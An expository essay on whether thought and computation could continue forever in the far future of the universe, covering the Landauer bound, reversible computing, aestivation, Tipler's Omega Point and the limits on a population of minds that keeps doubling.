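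A more flexible schedule would work even for a field that fades more slowly. If the horizon's temperature falls only as *t*^(−0.1), the civilization can let its own temperature fall at the same rate and the fraction of time it spends awake fall as *t*^(−0.9). Its rate of thought then falls as 1/*t*, which still adds up to infinitely many thoughts. Its power falls as *t*^(−1.1), so it uses only a finite amount of energy. By the same equations, the complexity of each thought could also rise without bound, as long as it rose more slowly than the temperature fell. The horizon's entropy grows too, so it would no longer cap the number of states. The civilization would still need an alarm clock that never fails.

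If dark energy fades faster, the acceleration ends and the permanent horizon disappears. The universe is then much like the one Dyson assumed in 1979, so the same hopes and objections apply.

If dark energy only faded, gravity would keep slowing the expansion of a universe without curvature but would never reverse it. Such a universe would collapse if dark energy became negative, so that it pulled instead of pushing.

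The worst case is dark energy that gets stronger, for which Krauss and Starkman find much tighter limits. The horizon shrinks and becomes hotter, so computation takes more energy the longer one waits. It is therefore better to compute where the energy is found than to bring the energy home first, by a factor of up to 10¹⁰ if *w* = −1.2. If *w* stayed at that value, a Big Rip would tear everything apart in roughly 55 billion years.

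| Dark energy | Temperature of the horizon | Endless thinking | Unbounded growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays constant | stops at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K | no, if each thought has to erase something | no, if the number of states is finite |
| fades, but acceleration continues | falls towards zero | possible with hibernation | energy and heat allow it |
| fades until acceleration ends | no permanent horizon | possible with hibernation | energy and heat allow it |
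| becomes negative | the universe collapses | only by speeding up before the end | only by speeding up before the end |
| keeps strengthening at a fixed *w* below −1 | rises | no | no |

### Why measurements cannot settle the infinite future

DESI has finished its main survey, and the first dark energy results from all five years of data are expected in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*. Those results may well show whether dark energy has changed during the past 11 billion years, but they cannot show which row of the table describes our universe.

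One problem is that any error bar around *w* = −1, however small, includes values that lead to opposite answers about whether thought can continue without limit. Suppose *w* is −0.9999 and stays there. No planned survey could distinguish this from −1, since the best current estimates of *w*₀ have an uncertainty of about 0.04. For the next trillion years the universe would behave almost exactly as if dark energy were constant. But H would halve in about 100 trillion years and keep falling towards zero, so a careful civilization could have infinitely many thoughts instead of a finite number.

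The formula for *w*(*a*) cannot reliably predict the far future either. With the best fit from *Supernovae Unite*, *w* passes +1 when the universe is about four times its present size, and then rises without end. A *w* above 1 would mean a pressure greater than the energy density, which ordinary theories of matter and fields do not allow. Researchers chose the formula because it summarizes the past with two numbers, and many theories that fit those numbers predict different futures.

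A firm detection of change in dark energy would not settle what it will do in the future. A field that is losing energy today could come to rest at a value slightly above zero and act as a cosmological constant from then on, with a lower horizon temperature and a larger but still finite limit. It could also come to rest below zero, in which case the universe would collapse. Even if dark energy has been constant so far, it could be in a temporary state that decays long after the last star has burned out. To predict which of these will happen, physicists would need a well-tested theory of what dark energy is, and they do not have one.

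## A reversible computer with a fixed memory

The limit of 10¹²⁰ bits in an accelerating universe applies only to computation that erases information. A computer that erased nothing could in principle compute forever on a finite store of energy, even in a universe that had stopped getting colder. But if its memory is fixed, it will eventually repeat itself.

### Computing without erasing

An ordinary computer constantly loses information. If it computes "A and B" for two bits and gets 0, the result does not show whether the inputs were 00, 01 or 10. Landauer argued that any useful computer has to lose information, because even if it saved a record of every step, it would eventually have to erase that record to make room for another.

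In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett (1973) found a way to clear the record without erasing it. The computer first does the calculation and saves whatever it would normally throw away. It then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally, it runs the calculation backwards, which clears the record one entry at a time. The copying is reversible too, because subtracting the original from the copy leaves the memory blank again.

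Suppose the task is to halve 13 three times, rounding down. An ordinary computer goes from 13 to 6, 3 and 1, and it cannot recover the 13 from the 1, because all the whole numbers from 8 to 15 lead to 1. A reversible computer saves the remainders, so it can recover the 13.

| Stage | Working number | Saved remainders | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 13 | none | blank |
| halve | 6 | 1 | blank |
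| halve | 3 | 1, 0 | blank |
| halve | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | blank |
| copy the answer | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| double and add the last remainder | 3 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| double and add the last remainder | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| double and add the last remainder | 13 | none | 1 |

The computer ends with the original number, the answer and no remainders.

For a calculation of *n* steps with an answer *l* symbols long, Bennett's machine takes 4*n* + 4*l* + 5 steps. (He splits each original step into writing and moving, and the machine does everything once forwards and once backwards.) A million-step calculation with a 100-symbol answer takes 4,000,405 steps. The memory is a bigger problem, since the record alone fills *n* + 1 squares of tape. Bennett reduces it by dividing the calculation into segments and clearing the record after each one. If the ordinary calculation uses *s* squares, the extra storage falls to about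 2√(*ns*). With *s* = 100, a million steps need about 20,000 extra squares instead of a million, but the time doubles again.

*Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* describes a later version of the method. The computer saves a checkpoint halfway, continues to the end, and then repeats the first half to clear the checkpoint. It treats each half in the same way, then each quarter, and so on. A calculation of 1,024 segments needs only 11 checkpoints at a time, but the computer has to run 59,049 segments, counting repeats. According to *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games*, another method needs only a fixed multiple of the original memory. Its running time can grow exponentially, but a mind with endless time could still use it.

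Reversible steps still take some energy because of friction, but the energy per step is proportional to the computer's speed. The power is therefore proportional to the square of the speed, as it is for Dyson's civilization, so a computer that slows down at the right rate can take infinitely many steps on a finite amount of energy. Dyson's civilization needs an ever colder universe to do this, but a reversible computer could do it at a constant temperature.

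### Testing the Landauer bound

The Landauer bound went untested for fifty years because nobody could measure such small amounts of heat. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account of the first test, published in 2012. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres wide, floating in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, creating a trap at each. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right.

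To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the traps from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left, whichever trap it had started in, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and averaged it over hundreds of repetitions. As they made the erasure slower, the average heat approached the Landauer bound. The bead ended up on the left at most about 95 percent of the time. The theoretical minimum heat for such an incomplete erasure is 0.49 kT, compared with kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT, for a complete one.

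Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. A camera located a fluorescent particle every hundredth of a second, and a computer applied the electric force that a pair of traps would have exerted on it. For very slow cycles, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT per erasure. In a control experiment, they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but did not push the particle to one side, so nothing was erased, and the work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Single erasures sometimes took less work than the Landauer minimum, which applies only to the average.

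*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a quantum test with a single atom. It also reports that electric charge can move through a resistor while losing much less energy than kT ln 2, as long as no information is lost. *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024) extends the tests to ultracold gases, in which many quantum particles interact.

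Reversible hardware is still at an early stage. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip that recovers part of the energy its circuits use. Such chips are meant first to waste less energy than ordinary ones, whose energy use is far above the Landauer bound. Jun and colleagues put the lowest energy of an electronic switching operation in 2014 at about 1,000 kT, while Bennett estimated that the machinery that copies and reads genes uses 5 to 50 kT per step.

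### Norton's objections

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, has long disputed the theory behind these experiments. The dispute grew out of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics by sorting molecules. In a simple version, the demon traps one molecule in half of a box, finds out which half it is in, and lets it push a piston, which turns kT ln 2 of heat into work. The usual explanation is that the demon gains nothing because it has to record one bit, and erasing that bit takes as much work as the molecule supplied.

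John Earman and John Norton replied in 1999 that this explanation is either unnecessary or insufficient. If the demon obeys the second law, it must fail anyway, and if it is exempt from the law, no rule about information can stop it. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, concedes that the objection has some merit, but thinks the principle still explains which operations take energy.

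Earman and Norton also described a demon that seems to erase nothing. It follows one of two reversible programs, depending on whether the molecule is on the left or the right. Bennett answers that both programs end by returning the demon to the same first instruction. Its state then no longer shows which program it followed, so it has erased one bit of information. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) instead holds that entropy must increase when the demon measures. This disagreement makes little difference to a mind that keeps observing with a fixed memory, because it has to measure and erase repeatedly.

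Norton published a more important objection in 2013. He argued that random thermal motion can push a molecule-sized machine backwards as well as forwards, so making any step finish reliably creates more entropy than the Landauer minimum, even if the step erases nothing. For 20 to 1 odds that a step has finished, the machine must create about 3k of entropy, more than four times the minimum for erasing a bit.

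Bennett's 1973 paper already contains a reply, which is that individual steps do not have to be reliable. A computer can wander back and forth as long as it drifts forwards on average, and it needs an extra push only at the end, to stop it wandering away from the answer. If each step uses a thousandth of kT, a final push of about 8 kT gives a 95 percent chance of finding the computer at the answer.

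This works for any single calculation, but endless thinking has no last step. For a finite store of energy to last forever, the push at each step would have to weaken so fast that random motion eventually outweighed it, and the computer would keep drifting back to its earliest states. A clock could drive the computer forwards, but the clock would have the same problem. Norton's objection is therefore stronger against endless reversible computation than against a long but finite computation. The experiments do not settle the matter, because they count only the work done on the particle and not the energy used by the camera, the computer and the laser.

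### Why a fixed memory must repeat

Suppose reversible computers work perfectly. A memory of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible states, so within 2^*n* steps a closed machine must return to a state it has already been in. If the machine is also deterministic, each state determines the next, so from then on it repeats the same states forever. The *n* bits must include everything in the machine that can change, such as its program and any counter that records its age.

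With *n* = 3, a machine has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. The table shows three possible machines, each starting at 3. If a result is above 7, the machine keeps only the remainder after division by 8.

| Rule | States | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| add 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3 | returns to the start after eight steps |
| add 2 | 3, 5, 7, 1, 3 | returns to the start after four steps |
| square | 3, 1, 1, 1 | stays at 1 forever |

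The two adding machines are reversible, since subtraction undoes each step. The squaring machine is not, because 1, 3, 5 and 7 all lead to 1. A reversible machine always returns to the state it started in. If it returned to a later state first, that state would have two predecessors, which reversibility rules out. A reversible mind that became good at chess would therefore eventually lose the skill, whereas an irreversible one could settle permanently into its best strategy. The reversible mind would not notice that it was repeating itself, because a memory of the previous round would put it in a different state.

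Dyson's estimate for a human being is about 10²³ bits, which gives a number of states with about 3 × 10²² digits. Even at 10⁴³ steps per second, the number of seconds before the machine runs out of states is only 43 digits shorter. Much of Dyson's figure has nothing to do with thinking, but if only a hundred-millionth of it counts, *n* is 10¹⁵ and the number of states still has about 300 trillion digits. By comparison, an 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion moments at Dyson's rate of one per second.

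Such a mind would take an unimaginably long time to run out of new thoughts, but it eventually would. It could exist forever and perform an unlimited number of operations, yet it would have at most 2^*n* different thoughts. Treating a long series of states as one thought doesn't raise this limit, because the first state in the series determines the rest. This case therefore supports persistence and endless thinking, but not endless growth.

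To avoid repetition, the machine would need a memory that grows without limit. Physics seems to rule this out for a machine of fixed size and energy. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, give a formula known as the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information in a region to

2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits

where *R* is the region's radius and *E* its total energy, including mass. A kilogram of matter within 10 centimetres of a central point can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Since the limit rises with *R*, it does not stop the memory of an expanding system, such as Dyson's cloud, from growing.

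### What random input changes

A machine with random input need not settle into a cycle. If a one-bit machine sets its bit by a coin toss at each step, the sequence of 0s and 1s will almost certainly never become periodic. But the machine still has only two states, and it will soon have been in both. Random input can keep changing the order of a machine's states forever, but it can't increase their number. An observer with unlimited memory could keep recording a sequence that never repeats, while a machine with *n* bits of memory could store at most *n* bits of it at a time.

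Information about the world is more useful than coin tosses, but the same limit applies to it. Once the memory is full, the mind can learn something new only by giving up something old.

### Observing, forgetting and correcting errors

Writing an observation into blank memory is reversible, but a fixed memory has limited blank space. The machine can clear the results of its own reasoning without erasing anything, by working them out again, subtracting one copy from the other, and running the calculation backwards. It cannot do this with an observation unless something else in its memory implies the same fact. A mind that continues to make observations must therefore keep erasing information. Krauss and Starkman allow that some form of existence, "even nirvana", might be possible without this, but they do not think it sensible to call that life.

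Correcting errors also requires erasure. Suppose a computer stores each bit three times and restores any copy that differs from the other two. The states 000, 100, 010 and 001 then all become 000, and the information about which copy was wrong has to go somewhere. The computer can record it in a spare register, but must clear the register before reusing it. According to *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (2026), the minimum energy for clearing it depends on the entropy of the record. If each copy flips with a probability of one in a thousand between corrections, the record has an entropy of about 0.034 bits, so the minimum is about a thirtieth of the energy needed to erase a full bit.

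Quantum computers have the same problem, although their basic operations are reversible. *Thermodynamic limitations on fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2024) points out that the heat from clearing the registers can warm the machine and cause more errors. If the machine gets too warm, errors accumulate faster than it can correct them.

Rare errors take little energy to correct, but at a constant temperature even a tiny constant rate of errors takes an infinite amount over endless time. Without correction, a reversible machine fails quickly, because it keeps whatever noise gets in. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, prove that if noise flips each bit with probability *p* at every step, the information in the machine after *m* steps is at most

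(1 − 2*p*)^(2*m*) × *n* bits

If *p* is one percent, a machine with 10¹⁵ bits has less than one bit of information left after 855 steps. If *p* is one in a million, reaching that point takes about 8.6 million steps.

Spare copies can delay this, but in the construction that Aharonov and colleagues describe, every step uses up two thirds of the copies, so a 100-step calculation would have to start with about 5 × 10⁴⁷ copies of each bit. A steady supply of blank bits would solve the problem, but a machine with a fixed memory can get them only by erasing old data. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) proves a similar result for grids of cells that all follow the same reversible rule. Taati notes that insulation can reduce the noise but never remove it completely.

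### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization that has to erase some bits might do best to save its energy until erasing a bit takes less energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that alien civilizations may be doing this now. They call it aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. Such waiting would help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens.

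Space will eventually cool to a minimum temperature about 10³⁰ times lower than today's, and the same energy will then be enough for up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth could power more computation in the far future than the observable universe could today.

Sandberg and colleagues expect the actual gain to be smaller but still enormous. A computer's own heat keeps it warmer than its surroundings, and below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin most errors come from quantum tunnelling, which cooling does not reduce. They calculate that a civilization with the matter of a supercluster of galaxies could carry out about 10⁹³ erasures at that temperature. If it ran as cold as possible, it could reach 10¹¹⁵, but it would have to wait about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure for the heat to escape.

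In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that there is no need to wait for space to cool. An erasure has to move entropy somewhere, but that need not be the background radiation. Anything whose entropy is below its maximum can absorb more. They call the shortfall negentropy, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit at any time, whatever the temperature of space.

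For example, suppose a civilization has a hot block and a cold block. A heat engine between them can power erasures and put the entropy into the colder block until they reach the same temperature. If the blocks are well insulated, no heat escapes into space, and the civilization loses nothing by starting now because it can still use their warmth when space is colder.

Waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every source of usable energy within it. The only source left is then the temperature difference between this matter and space. Suppose the matter is at 3 kelvin and its heat capacity is constant. Bennett and colleagues' formula implies that it can power about 3,200 times as many erasures if the civilization waits for space to cool to 0.003 kelvin as it can if the civilization starts when space is at 1.5 kelvin. They argue that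 even this gain might not require waiting if the civilization can enclose some of the background radiation and put entropy there too.

The reply is convincing that a civilization need not sleep to benefit from a colder universe, since it could use today's differences first and still benefit from the lower temperature later. However, it would have to keep in almost all of its waste heat for more than a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues leave open how good insulation can be and whether their conclusions hold in a realistic model of the expanding universe. If much of the heat leaks out, saving energy for later becomes more attractive.

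The reply also weakens aestivation as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, because it gives aliens a reason to take control of as much matter as possible early on, and we might be able to see them doing so. Sandberg and colleagues had argued that aliens could leave the stars alone, since an average star loses only about 0.07 percent of its mass by shining. But on the negentropy view, letting starlight escape means losing a chance to erase bits.

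If space eventually stops cooling, neither strategy makes thinking endless for a mind that must keep erasing.

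## Tipler's Omega Point: infinite computation in a collapsing universe

If the universe collapses, space gets hotter, erasing a bit takes more and more energy, and time itself ends at a finite date. The physicist Frank Tipler argues that life could still perform infinitely many operations before then, by thinking faster and faster on energy from the collapse. He calls the final state the Omega Point. Dyson's 1979 paper gave him the idea, as he told Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*

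Tipler's universe is closed, meaning that space has a finite volume but no edge. Light travelling straight ahead would eventually return to where it started, like a traveller circling the Earth. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler (1994) sets three conditions for life to last forever in such a universe. Information processing must continue somewhere until the universe ends. The total amount processed must be infinite, counting only results that can still reach that place. The amount of information stored in memory must also grow without limit, because a machine with finite memory would eventually repeat itself.

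### Enough power for the temperature

By the Landauer bound, a power P at temperature T is enough to erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second. An infinite total therefore requires that

∫ (P/T) d*t* = ∞

where the integral runs from now until the end.

Let τ be the time left before the end. If P/T rises as 1/τ, life can process as many bits between ten seconds and one second before the end as between one second and a tenth of a second, and as many again each time τ falls by another factor of ten. This happens infinitely many times, so the total is infinite. If P/T rises only as 1/√τ, each interval allows about a third as many bits as the one before, so the total is finite. In general, a quantity that rises as τ^(−*s*) has an infinite total before the end if *s* is 1 or more.

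Because the temperature keeps rising, the total energy used must also be infinite.

### Energy from an uneven collapse

In Tipler's scenario, the energy comes from gravity. Tipler (2007) explains in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* that in a closed universe, the positive energy of matter and radiation and the negative energy of gravity add up to zero. The positive energy can therefore grow without limit as long as the gravitational energy keeps becoming more negative, as it does in a collapse.

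Life needs a temperature difference to use this energy, and an uneven collapse provides one. If the universe shrinks to a tenth of its length in one direction and stays the same size in the other two, radiation travelling in the shortened direction becomes ten times as hot as the rest. An ideal heat engine working between these temperatures could turn 90 percent of the heat it absorbed into work. Barrow and Hervik's engine, which runs on uneven expansion, uses the same principle.

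Tipler calculates the energy that would be available if the universe went straight from a collapse in one direction to a collapse in another. The volume is proportional to the remaining time, τ, and the energy of the uneven motion rises as 1/τ. Life can draw power that rises as 1/τ², while the average temperature rises only as τ^(−1/3). P/T therefore rises as τ^(−5/3), which easily meets the condition. Each time τ falls to a thousandth of its value, the total number of bits processed rises about a hundredfold.

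### Why Dyson reached the opposite conclusion

Dyson had considered a closed universe and found "no escape from frying". He assumed it would collapse evenly, so that the temperature T of the background radiation rose as τ^(−2/3). On his scaling hypothesis, a creature at that temperature thinks at a speed proportional to T and needs power proportional to T². It would therefore use infinite energy but have only a finite number of thoughts.

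| | Dyson's even collapse | Tipler's uneven collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | rises as τ^(−2/3) | rises as τ^(−1/3) |
| Power used | rises as τ^(−4/3) | rises as τ^(−2) |
| Power divided by temperature | rises as τ^(−2/3) | rises as τ^(−5/3) |
| Total energy used | infinite | infinite |
| Total information processed | finite | infinite |

A creature that ran hotter than its surroundings could think faster. If its temperature rose as 1/τ, even Dyson's formula would give it infinitely many thoughts, although the number would grow only as the logarithm of 1/τ. The power it needed would rise as 1/τ², the same rate as Tipler's supply. Dyson ruled this out because it takes infinite energy, and an even collapse has no temperature differences to extract it from.

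Dyson and Tipler also disagree about what limits the speed of thought. Dyson's creature has a fixed complexity and a speed that depends on its temperature, while Tipler counts every bit that the available power could process, however many minds or machines that would take.

Dyson wondered whether intelligent life could escape the collapse of a closed universe by rearranging matter and energy so that part of the universe expanded forever. He did not know whether this was possible.

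### Keeping the universe in contact

In an ordinary closed universe, regions lose contact with each other before the end. If the universe contains only matter and collapses evenly, light can circle it at most once between the Big Bang and the final moment. Near the end, event horizons separate even close neighbours. A mind would break up into parts that could no longer exchange signals, and each part could draw energy only from its own shrinking region.

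An uneven collapse removes the horizons in the direction that is shortening, because light can circle the universe in that direction many times. Tipler estimates that the universe has to shrink by a factor of about 70 for each circuit, or about 340,000 for one circuit in each of the three directions. To keep every region in contact, the direction of shortening would have to change infinitely many times. All paths through spacetime would then end at what mathematicians count as a single point, hence the name Omega Point.

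The physicist Charles Misner had proposed similar switching for the Big Bang, but gave up the idea because it was so unlikely. Without intervention, a universe would almost always start to shrink in all directions long before light had travelled all the way around it.

Tipler's answer is that life would steer the collapse. The collapse is chaotic, so small changes have large effects later, and James Yorke and colleagues had shown that small, well-chosen pushes can guide a chaotic system into a state it would almost never reach by itself. Life would push by rearranging matter and energy. Steering only one region would create horizons around it, so life would have to push everywhere, which would require filling the universe soon after the collapse began. Tipler conceded in 1994 that nobody knew whether the switch from one direction to another was chaotic enough to steer, but he predicted that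 it was.

Tipler says in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography* that steering the collapse would take infinitely many adjustments. As with the alarm clocks of Dyson's sleepers, the risk of failure would have to shrink fast enough from one adjustment to the next to leave a chance that all of them succeed.

### Endless from inside, complete from outside

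At any moment before the end, life has performed finitely many operations and has infinitely many still to come. For those inside, the infinity is potential, and their subjective time never runs out. With a microsecond left, they would still have time for any project they liked, as Deutsch (1997), in *Famous Physicist Defends the Physics of OPT*, explains. (The text is a chapter of Deutsch's book *The Fabric of Reality*, which Tipler put online with his own replies.)

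Someone who thinks all times are equally real can also consider this history as a whole. It has a finite length but contains infinitely many operations, so it is an actual infinity. Craig, who thinks only the present exists, could accept the description from inside the history and reject this one. Ćirković lists an exchange in *Nature* in which William Press and Tipler argued over whether it makes sense to say that an actual infinity of events happens before the end.

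Tipler's universe has no moment after all the computation is done, whereas an accelerating Turing machine reaches such a moment, when somebody can read the answer. *Anyone for eternity*, a review of Tipler's book in the London Review of Books, says that intelligent life in a crucial sense "will have lasted for ever", but there is no later time at which this would be true. For the same reason, life could not use its infinite computation to solve the halting problem. Tipler notes that the result would be available only at the end of time unless someone could send it back by time travel.

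Tipler nevertheless calls the Omega Point omniscient. Deutsch objects that nothing exists at the final point to know anything. In his view, "the Omega Point knows X" can mean only that somebody learns X before the end and nobody ever forgets it. Tipler replies that the Omega Point is as real as the square root of 2, which is also the limit of an endless series. But the limit of a series of minds need not be a mind, just as the square root of 2 is the limit of a series of fractions but is not itself a fraction.

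### Memory that grows with the heat

Tipler's third condition requires memory to grow without limit. The Bekenstein bound allows this because the maximum information is proportional to energy times radius, and in his calculation the energy rises faster than the radius shrinks. By the time the universe has shrunk to a tenth of its width, both the limit on memory and the total information processed have risen a hundredfold, so life could go on remembering a fixed share of what it has processed, whereas Dyson's civilization would have to forget almost everything.

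Even with a high limit, life would still need something to store information in. Atoms can't store information once the radiation is hot enough to break them up, so Tipler suggests that life would then use waves that fill the whole universe. For later stages, he predicts that the number of possible particle states must grow without limit as energy rises, since otherwise there would be nothing to hold the information.

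Deutsch argues that intelligence would have to grow too. The collapse becomes more violent and harder to steer as the end approaches, so life would have to improve its technology infinitely many times, and each improvement would require new knowledge. In Tipler's universe, unlike in the earlier physical cases, a mind that stopped improving would therefore die. But the need for an improvement doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. Deutsch expects these minds to make mistakes on an enormous scale, and a single failure to speed up in time would kill them.

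### Tipler's predictions

Tipler insisted that his theory was testable physics, and in 1994 he published several predictions.

| Quantity | Prediction | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | about 125 GeV |
| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 GeV | about 173 GeV |
| Hubble constant, in km/s per megaparsec | at most 45 | about 67 to 73 |

The Higgs prediction is too high by 95 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, the unit physicists use for particle masses), almost five times its stated margin of error. The top quark prediction was right, and Tipler made it before physicists discovered the particle, but earlier experiments had already narrowed the mass to between about 110 and 200 GeV.

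The Higgs mass mattered because life would need time to move its memory from atoms to waves. Tipler proposed that life could gain this time by using the uneven collapse to weaken the energy of the Higgs field, so that a repulsive cosmological constant would slow the contraction for a while. This would work better with a heavier Higgs boson, so he predicted the largest mass he thought the known laws allowed. The measured mass refutes this prediction, but not the calculation of energy from an uneven collapse, which does not depend on the Higgs boson.

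In 2024, Tipler told Horgan that most of his predictions had been wrong. He had expected the universe to accelerate while contracting, not while expanding, and he now calls the link he had assumed between the Higgs field and gravity "nonsense". The acceleration is a more serious problem than the particle masses. Tipler wrote in 2007 that if it continues forever, life will die out and his theory is false.

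Tipler proposed that life would stop the acceleration of the universe's expansion. He attributes the acceleration to the excess of matter over antimatter, so if life converted enough matter into energy, the expansion would slow down and reverse. Life would have to do this everywhere, but by his estimate nobody from Earth can travel more than about 10 billion light years. He concluded that other civilizations must exist to do the rest, roughly one in each region of that size.

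Tipler believes that the laws of physics require all this. Stephen Hawking had argued that when a black hole evaporates completely, it destroys information, which quantum mechanics forbids. Tipler infers that the universe must end before any black hole has finished evaporating. But Martin Rees told him that he and many other physicists do not accept Hawking's argument, and if information can escape from an evaporating black hole, the universe does not have to end.

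### Computing below the Planck length

George Ellis and David Coule published a criticism of Tipler's theory in 1994. According to Tipler's *Genesis*, they used a version of the Bekenstein bound in which the maximum amount of information falls to zero as the universe shrinks, so no memory could survive. Tipler replies that this version cannot hold in a universe without event horizons. If it did, the entropy already in the universe would have to start falling once the radiation reached 50,000 GeV, which would break the second law of thermodynamics at energies where known physics should still work. His reply assumes that life has already removed the horizons.

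A harder problem is that the computation would have to continue under conditions that known physics does not cover. Tipler expected the collapse to begin in about 10¹⁸ years, when the universe would be very roughly 10¹⁸ light years across. If the universe then shrank by a factor of 70 for each circuit of light, it would be smaller than the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metre, after fewer than 40 circuits. Infinitely many circuits would have to follow. Tipler accepts that almost all the computation would take place below the Planck length. He thinks a theory of quantum gravity from the 1960s is reliable there, but no experiment has tested it under such conditions. Deutsch concedes that without an adequate theory of quantum gravity, nobody can say whether anything could serve as a computer at that stage.

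Tipler's religious claims have attracted the fiercest criticism. He identifies the Omega Point with God and expects it to resurrect the dead by simulating everyone who could ever have lived. Mutschler, in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, calls this a "scientistic myth" that treats physics as metaphysics. *Colonising the Galaxies* describes Ellis's review of Tipler's book in *Nature* as "extremely savage". Deutsch points out that we cannot know what such distant minds would want. A medieval builder who foresaw modern engineering might have predicted mile-high cathedrals, but nobody has chosen to build one. These objections do not affect the physics, because life could compute without limit and still not resurrect anyone.

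### Deutsch's defence and change of mind

Deutsch wanted to keep Tipler's physics without the theology. He started from what he calls the Turing principle, that it is physically possible to build a universal computer. Such a computer may need any amount of memory and any number of steps, so the universe must not limit either. In 1997, he thought the only plausible kind of universe that met this requirement was one that ended in an Omega Point, and he inferred that ours must end that way.

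He anticipated the objection that we have only ever seen computers perform finitely many steps. He answered that every scientific theory goes beyond a finite set of observations, and that a principle of merely approximate universality would explain nothing. But if Krauss and Starkman's limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits were correct, every computer that anyone has built would still work exactly as it does now, and the theory of computation would be just as useful. The success of computers therefore gives little reason to expect an infinite future.

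In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch accepted that the accelerating expansion of the universe had ruled out Omega Point models. He suggested that life might instead learn to use dark energy as a source of power, collecting it over ever greater distances and thinking ever more slowly. Knowledge could then keep growing forever without the universe collapsing.

### If dark energy turned negative

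If dark energy became negative, the universe would collapse. Near the end, dark energy would hardly matter, because the energy of the universe's uneven contraction would far exceed it. Life could then draw on the kind of energy source Tipler described.

But Tipler also needs space to be closed, and negative dark energy would make even an infinite universe collapse. No civilization could fill an infinite universe or send light around it, and Tipler proves that a universe without event horizons must be closed. He says he can rule out collapses caused by a negative cosmological constant, but *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* does not include his argument.

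If our universe is closed, its farthest point is more than 400 billion light years away today, because curvature contributes less than 1 percent to the density that governs the expansion. That is far beyond the event horizon that a cosmological constant would create. A collapse would let signals travel farther, but life might still be unable to reach the whole universe in time to steer it.

Another kind of field might make the steering unnecessary. *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* (Tipler, Graber and colleagues, 2000) shows that a changing form of dark energy with the right properties near the end of the collapse would remove the horizons by itself. No measurement so far suggests that such a field exists, and life would still have to find a way to compute in a universe smaller than the Planck length.

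## A population of minds that doubles for ever

In Tipler's scenario, life has to fill the universe before it can steer the collapse. A population that kept doubling would fill any finite region surprisingly soon. An endless succession of minds is logically possible, but each mind that stays alive needs matter to run on.

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes a similar point about the world economy. If it grows by 2 percent a year, it will double about every 35 years and be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could bring in matter from other large galaxies by then, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20.

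In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky reports some readers' objection that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. He thinks such an economy is imaginable but would not bet on it. The objection is weaker for a population of minds, because each additional mind needs material to store its own memories.

*Pigs in Cyberspace* estimates that a human-level mind would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits, that a bit might take only a few atoms, and that the solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. At ten atoms per bit, there would be room for 10⁴⁰ minds. A population that began with one mind would reach that number after only 133 doublings.

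### Why spreading out helps so little

The population could also spread to other stars. Suppose it starts with one superintelligent system and doubles every century, each system needs a star of its own, and ships travel at the speed of light. After *t* years there are 2^(*t*/100) systems. The ships have reached every star within *t* light years, and near the Sun there are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year, so the number of stars available is

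0.004 × (4/3)π*t*³ ≈ 0.017 *t*³

| Years | Systems | Stars within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 17 million |
| 2,000 | 1 million | 134 million |
| 2,500 | 34 million | 262 million |
| 2,850 | 380 million | 388 million |
| 3,000 | 1.07 billion | 452 million |
| 4,000 | 1.1 trillion | 1.07 billion |

The population outgrows its sphere after roughly 2,850 years. A sphere doubles in volume when its radius grows by 26 percent, which takes 26 years at a radius of 100 light years but 2,600 years at 10,000 light years. After about 385 years, the sphere takes more than a century to double, so the population can keep up its pace only by using stars it had left empty.

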